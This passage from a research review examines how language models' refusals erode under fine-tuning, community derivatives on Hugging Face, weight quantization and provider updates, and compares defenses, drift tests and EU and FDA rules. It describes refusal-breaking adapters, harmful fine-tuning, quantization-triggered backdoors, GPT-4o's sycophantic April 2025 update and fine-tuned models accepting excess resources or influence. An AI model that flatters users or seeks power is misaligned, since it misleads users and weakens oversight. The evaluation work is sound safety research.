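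The repair did well on standard tests. After LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, it cut unsafe answers to AdvBench requests from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 11.0% for Safe LoRA, and from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. It also raised Qwen's VISAGE score, a measure of its safety basin, from 21.1 to 56.1. But it left most of the weakness in later tokens. When answers to harmful requests began with a few tokens that weren't a refusal, the repaired Llama model gave harmful answers 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% without the repair and 47.4% before fine-tuning.

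The method doesn't bound how many refusals the model loses, because its constraint applies to the task. Even that constraint isn't strictly enforced in practice, since the researchers scale the step instead of explicitly limiting its size. Test loss on Dolly rose by about 0.2 in two of the three models.

### Mixing in safety data

Developers can also keep training the model to refuse while it learns the new task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several ways of doing this against methods that need no stored safety data. They gave a base Llama 2 model safety training, then used LoRA to fine-tune it on mathematics, film reviews or code. The table gives average attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests.

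| Method | Mathematics | Code | Mathematics, 10% harmful data | Code, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 46.4% | 76.7% | 86.9% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 0.4% | 16.6% | 6.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Safe LoRA | Not tested | Not tested | 24.4% | 35.5% |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a direct test of protecting weights by their curvature. It penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher matrix for safety data. EWC prevented less than a third of the safety damage from fine-tuning on mathematics. In fine-tuning on code, it lowered the share of programming problems solved from 20.7% to 8.5%. These results may be partly because the diagonal ignores how weights act together, though a different penalty strength might also have given a better balance between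 safety and task performance.

DER stores harmful requests with the aligned model's logits and penalizes the fine-tuned model when its logits differ from them. It needed few stored examples. After mathematics training with 10% harmful data, the attack success rate was 2.3% with 250 examples and 3.5% with 50. When 30% of the training data was harmful, the rate rose only to 4.8%. The main drawback was that the model refused more harmless prompts that look harmful. It refused 14.4% of them after mathematics training with DER, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning.

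A-GEM comes closest to offering a guarantee. At each step, it compares the task gradient with the gradient on stored safety examples. If the task step would raise the safety loss, it removes the part of the task gradient responsible. Alssum and colleagues write that this ensures the loss on the stored examples doesn't increase. This holds strictly only for infinitely small steps. With a real step, curvature can still raise the safety loss, much as in Springer and colleagues' Alignment Instability Condition. The guarantee also covers only the stored examples, and only their average loss, which can stay constant while the model stops refusing some requests.

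None of these defenses bounds how many refusals a model will lose. Freezing and projection strictly limit where an update can go, but limiting behavior would require a certificate for the whole permitted region. The penalties in AsFT, PACT, EWC and DER are weaker still, because the penalty can rise during training if the task loss falls enough to offset it. The evidence for them is better average results on the models and datasets that researchers have tried. Luo, Wang and colleagues' KL inequality can bound the change in the average refusal rate, but only after training.

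## What happens to models after release

In the experiments so far, researchers designed the updates themselves, often to cause damage. After a model's release, other people fine-tune it for their own purposes or compress it for cheaper hardware, and its developer may replace it with a new version under the same name.

### Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face

Developers share models on the website Hugging Face, including thousands of fine-tuned versions of popular open models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested whether such versions are less safe than the originals. The researchers collected 2,688 derivatives of four small models from a January 2026 census, then narrowed their tests to two of the four. They tested seven community versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B, along with two of Meta's own Llama releases and one of Alibaba's Qwen releases.

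The table compares each version with the company's chat model. The safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't help with, averaged over five benchmarks. The last column shows the change in the share of harmless requests the model accepts. Han and Takahashi measured the relative weight change in only one matrix, in a middle layer.

| Purpose of the fine-tuned version | Weight change | Safety score (points) | Harmless requests accepted (points) |
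|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: conversation and content safety | 18.3% | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama: writing code | 18.3% | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Llama: assessing cyber threats | 3.8% | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Llama: removing refusals | 3.4% | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Llama: step-by-step instructions | 2.4% | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Llama: calling functions | 1.3% | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Llama: generating API calls | 0.9% | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Qwen: competitive programming | 1.9% | −13.5 | −9.0 |
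| Qwen: checking content against rules | 1.3% | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen: harmful examples | 0.2% | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| Qwen: using tools | 0.1% | +18.5 | −29.7 |

The tool-using version of Qwen had the smallest weight change but the largest change in safety score. The change was toward safer behavior, and the model refused far more requests of every kind. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between weight change and loss of safety is 0.48, below the roughly 0.62 needed for significance at the 5% level.

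The two largest weight changes are probably misleading. Llama's base model also differs from the chat model by 18.3% in this matrix, so the developers of these two versions probably started from the base model. If so, their versions never had the chat model's safety training and can't have lost it.

Measuring a single layer can also miss an update entirely. Han and Takahashi's smaller test of models with 27 billion weights included an adapter that was built to break refusals and changes only layers 48 to 63. They measured the weights at layer 28 and found a change of 0.0%, but the model's average score across safety, cybersecurity, harmless requests and general ability fell by 3.8 points.

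The safety scores also have problems. A version of Llama modified to remove refusals lost only 1.9 points, perhaps because every model in the test received a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests. When the rule-checking version of Qwen labeled one harmful request a clear violation, the judge models counted its answer as a successful attack. In a related test, all three judges agreed on only about 22% of answers, so differences of a few points mean little.

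The sample can't show how common safety loss is, because Han and Takahashi favored models with detailed documentation and deliberately included some unsafe ones. Of the 1,298 model descriptions that passed their keyword filter, only 147 documented any safety measures or safety-related intent, so the typical model on the site is probably less well documented than those they tested.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and also found changes in both directions. Seven of the medical models violated safety rules less often than their counterparts, but the overall difference was not significant. The smaller version of Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart, while the larger version was safer.

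A larger survey, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), searched Hugging Face for models whose makers had removed safety guardrails. It found 12,360 related repositories, including 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. One model can account for many of these repositories. The survey covered only deliberate removal, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident.

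### How far rounding moves the weights

Compression usually means quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer bits. A common method of b-bit quantization divides a matrix into groups of weights, spaces 2^b allowed values evenly across each group's range, and rounds every weight to the nearest one. As *QuantiBias* (2026) explains, no weight can move by more than half the spacing, and removing one bit roughly doubles the error.

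Suppose a group's weights run from −0.05 to 0.05. Rounding them to 4 bits allows 16 values about 0.0067 apart, so no weight moves by more than about 0.0033. With 8 bits the limit is about 0.0002. If the errors are spread evenly within these limits, the typical 4-bit error is about 0.0019, or about 10% of a typical weight of 0.02. The typical 8-bit error is about 0.6%.

Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can change them more than fine-tuning does. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on Alpaca changed Qwen2.5-7B's weights by at most about 6%. But adding random noise of 0.001 to 0.003 per weight left that model's safety score almost unchanged, so if rounding behaves like random noise, it should leave most refusals intact.

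### Does rounding behave like random noise?

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested the effect of 4-bit quantization on three models with three or four billion weights. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to each of 562 harmful requests, and the models continued from there. In the other, the models answered 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusals, with no opening supplied. Kaya used a judge model to classify whether each answer complied with the request.

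Rounding to 8 bits changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of the harmful requests, but these changes nearly cancelled out, and no model's overall rate of harmful answers changed significantly. At 4 bits, the verdict changed on 8% to 18.5% of requests. The 18.5% was for Llama-3.2-3B, whose rate of harmful answers stayed exactly the same.

The 4-bit versions of two models did change overall, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued more of the harmful answers that Kaya had started, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. To test whether any error of the same size would have had the same effect, Kaya reversed the sign of every rounding error, shuffled the errors within each group, or replaced them with Gaussian noise.

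| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Default 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or Gaussian errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, another 4-bit method | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M, another 4-bit method | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Positive numbers mean more compliance. The sign reversal makes sense if the errors have a roughly linear effect. For a small update, the change in a refusal's margin is approximately the sum, over all weights, of each weight's change times the margin's sensitivity to that weight. Flipping the sign of every error flips the sign of that sum, while shuffling the errors gives sums that average close to zero.

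Kaya also scaled the real rounding error up and down, and behavior changed almost in proportion. Half the error lowered Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points. It hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text, so a developer who checked only that would probably have missed the drop in compliance.

Kaya concludes that the effect depends on the specific rounding error and not just its size. But individual random errors can still change behavior when their average effect is zero. The six random versions of Llama changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real rounding error changed it by −10.3 points, which is less than two standard deviations from the random versions' average, so the larger drop might be due to chance. Either way, a developer can't predict how one compressed copy will behave from the average over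 many random changes.

Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so its lower compliance doesn't mean that it became safer in a useful sense. The size of Qwen's change is uncertain. Kaya's own labels gave an increase of 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33), while the judge's gave 6.2.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) found a similar inconsistency in ordinary question answering. Rounding lowered the accuracy of a model with 0.6 billion weights by 3.4 points more than one draw of equally strong noise did. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, accuracy was 11.9 points higher with rounding than with noise.

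### Which refusals rounding changes

Rounding mostly changes answers that were already close to a boundary. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers during training, and modeled the chance of a flip as

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where m is the original margin, σ is the typical change that rounding makes to margins, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the same calculation as in the earlier example of random noise shifting a refusal's margin. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 89% of flips had margins below 2σ.

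Like Felicio's derivation, the formula assumes that errors don't favor one direction. Kaya's results contradict this assumption for some models. Large margins also don't prevent every flip. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one 4-bit version of a decision model changed 11 of the 18,125 answers that the original model gave with at least 90% confidence.

The effect of rounding weights on refusals varies widely among very small models. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models of up to 1.7 billion weights on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. After rounding to 4 bits, the share of requests not refused rose significantly in four models and fell significantly in none. It rose by 18.5 percentage points in SmolLM2-1.7B, where 28% of verdicts changed, but by only 0.4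 points in Llama-3.2-1B.

Some of the measured damage came from errors in the refusal detector. The first keyword list matched only a third of the refusals that human annotators marked in a sample. One family of models used a form of apostrophe that wasn't on the list, and other refusals came too late in the answer to be detected. After correction, the detector showed an average fall in refusals of 4.7 points, while estimates based on human labels put the rise in harmful compliance at only 2.6 points.

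In these tests, the 8-bit method's answers also depended on which other prompts the computer processed in the same batch. In six models, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as rounding did. A developer could easily mistake these changes for the effect of using fewer bits.

Using fewer bits can also make a model's refusal rate collapse suddenly. The clearest figures here come from *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which rounded the keys and values that a model stores while processing text and left the weights unchanged. Gemma-2-9B refused 98.3% of AdvBench requests with 3 bits and only 8.1% with 2.

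An attacker can exploit rounding. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. Each weight still moves only a limited distance, but the combined changes can be harmful. Certifying a model's behavior across a box of weights that contains every possible rounding would rule out this attack, but nobody has done this for a chat model.

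### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When a company updates a model on its own servers, outsiders usually can't measure the weights. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version became sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

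The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the new model mostly did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and safety tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

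OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that no launch is small. It didn't publish the size of the weight change, so the case can't show whether a small change in weights caused the sycophancy. The case does show that a developer can miss a change in behavior even with full access to the model and several kinds of tests. A refusal test wouldn't necessarily have detected the sycophancy, because a model can flatter users while still refusing to help with crimes.

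### Detecting drift from outside

Someone without access to a model's weights can compare its answers to the same questions before and after an update, but it is hard to know how much the answers would have differed anyway. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly sent identical prompts to GPT-4o mini and a Llama model with eight billion weights. At temperature 0, where answers should be repeatable, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini (about seven distinct answers in 30 runs) and 9% for Llama. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run gave a different answer.

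These figures measure only wording, and Nicholson excluded refusals. They show that different wording is poor evidence that a model was updated. But a safety comparison needs its own noise floor, because refusals also vary between runs of the same model, as Larsen found. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that training adds more variation. In its tests of 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, harmfulness scores varied even between models whose training differed only in the random seed.

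*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test that measures its own precision. Each model answers every question twice, and any difference between its two sets of answers is noise, because the model hasn't changed. A separate model classifies each answer as aligned or not, and the test compares the old and new models question by question.

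Kaplan calculates the minimum detectable drift from the noise, as 2.8 standard errors. A real change of that size has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. When the test finds no change, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. A developer can use this bound to see how large a change the test could have missed.

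The precision depends heavily on the number of questions. Kaplan's test of harmful requests had 35, and the smallest change it could reliably detect ranged from 11 to 23 points. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice lowered its refusal rate from 87% to 79%, which was within the noise. In one typical comparison, the minimum detectable drift was 14.7 points, and lowering it to 8.5 would take about 105 questions.

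Kaplan also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and operators can switch this off. The table shows how often each fine-tuned version turned down options that would give it more resources or influence than its task required, relative to the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
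|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on and 75% harmful data, Kaplan's test could have detected a drift of 3.2 points but detected none. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted by 30.4 points. The first result therefore held only for the setting tested, and an operator who later switched off reasoning to save money would see very different behavior.

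A precise test can also measure the wrong behavior. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of misalignment, Kaplan found clear changes in two while the overall score stayed the same. The final test covers self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and harmful requests, but not sycophancy. It also compares versions that Kaplan made deliberately, so its ability to detect a company's unannounced update is still unknown.

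### What regulators use instead of weight distance

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the EU's test for companies that modify someone else's model is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The compute threshold, a third of the compute used for the original training, is only an indicator of such a change.

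The compute used to modify a model is a poor indicator of whether the model has lost its refusals. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so five passes over 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each would take about 10^16 operations for a model with seven billion weights. A run of this kind by Peng and colleagues raised the success rate of attacks on Llama 2 to 95.4%. For an original model trained with 10^23 operations, the level at which the European Commission generally starts to treat models as general-purpose, the threshold would be about three million times the compute of such a run. Rounding the weights can also weaken refusals, and it requires no training.

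The compute test also doesn't apply when a company updates its own model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), later training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life cycle, so the GPT-4o update would not have created a new model, however much compute it used. The Code of Practice does cover such updates to the most advanced models. However, its conditions for counting a model as "similarly safe or safer" rely partly on benchmark scores, so a developer would need to know how large a difference the benchmark could miss.

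The European Commission calls its guidelines on these rules non-binding but bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since August 2026. High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, come under separate rules, which the EU has postponed until December 2027 or later. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that most systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. Whether a change is significant is again a matter of judgment, and the rules set no numerical limit on changes to the weights.

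The US Food and Drug Administration has a procedure closer to a certificate. The maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the maker will implement and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application for each one, but still has to run the planned tests on the updated device.
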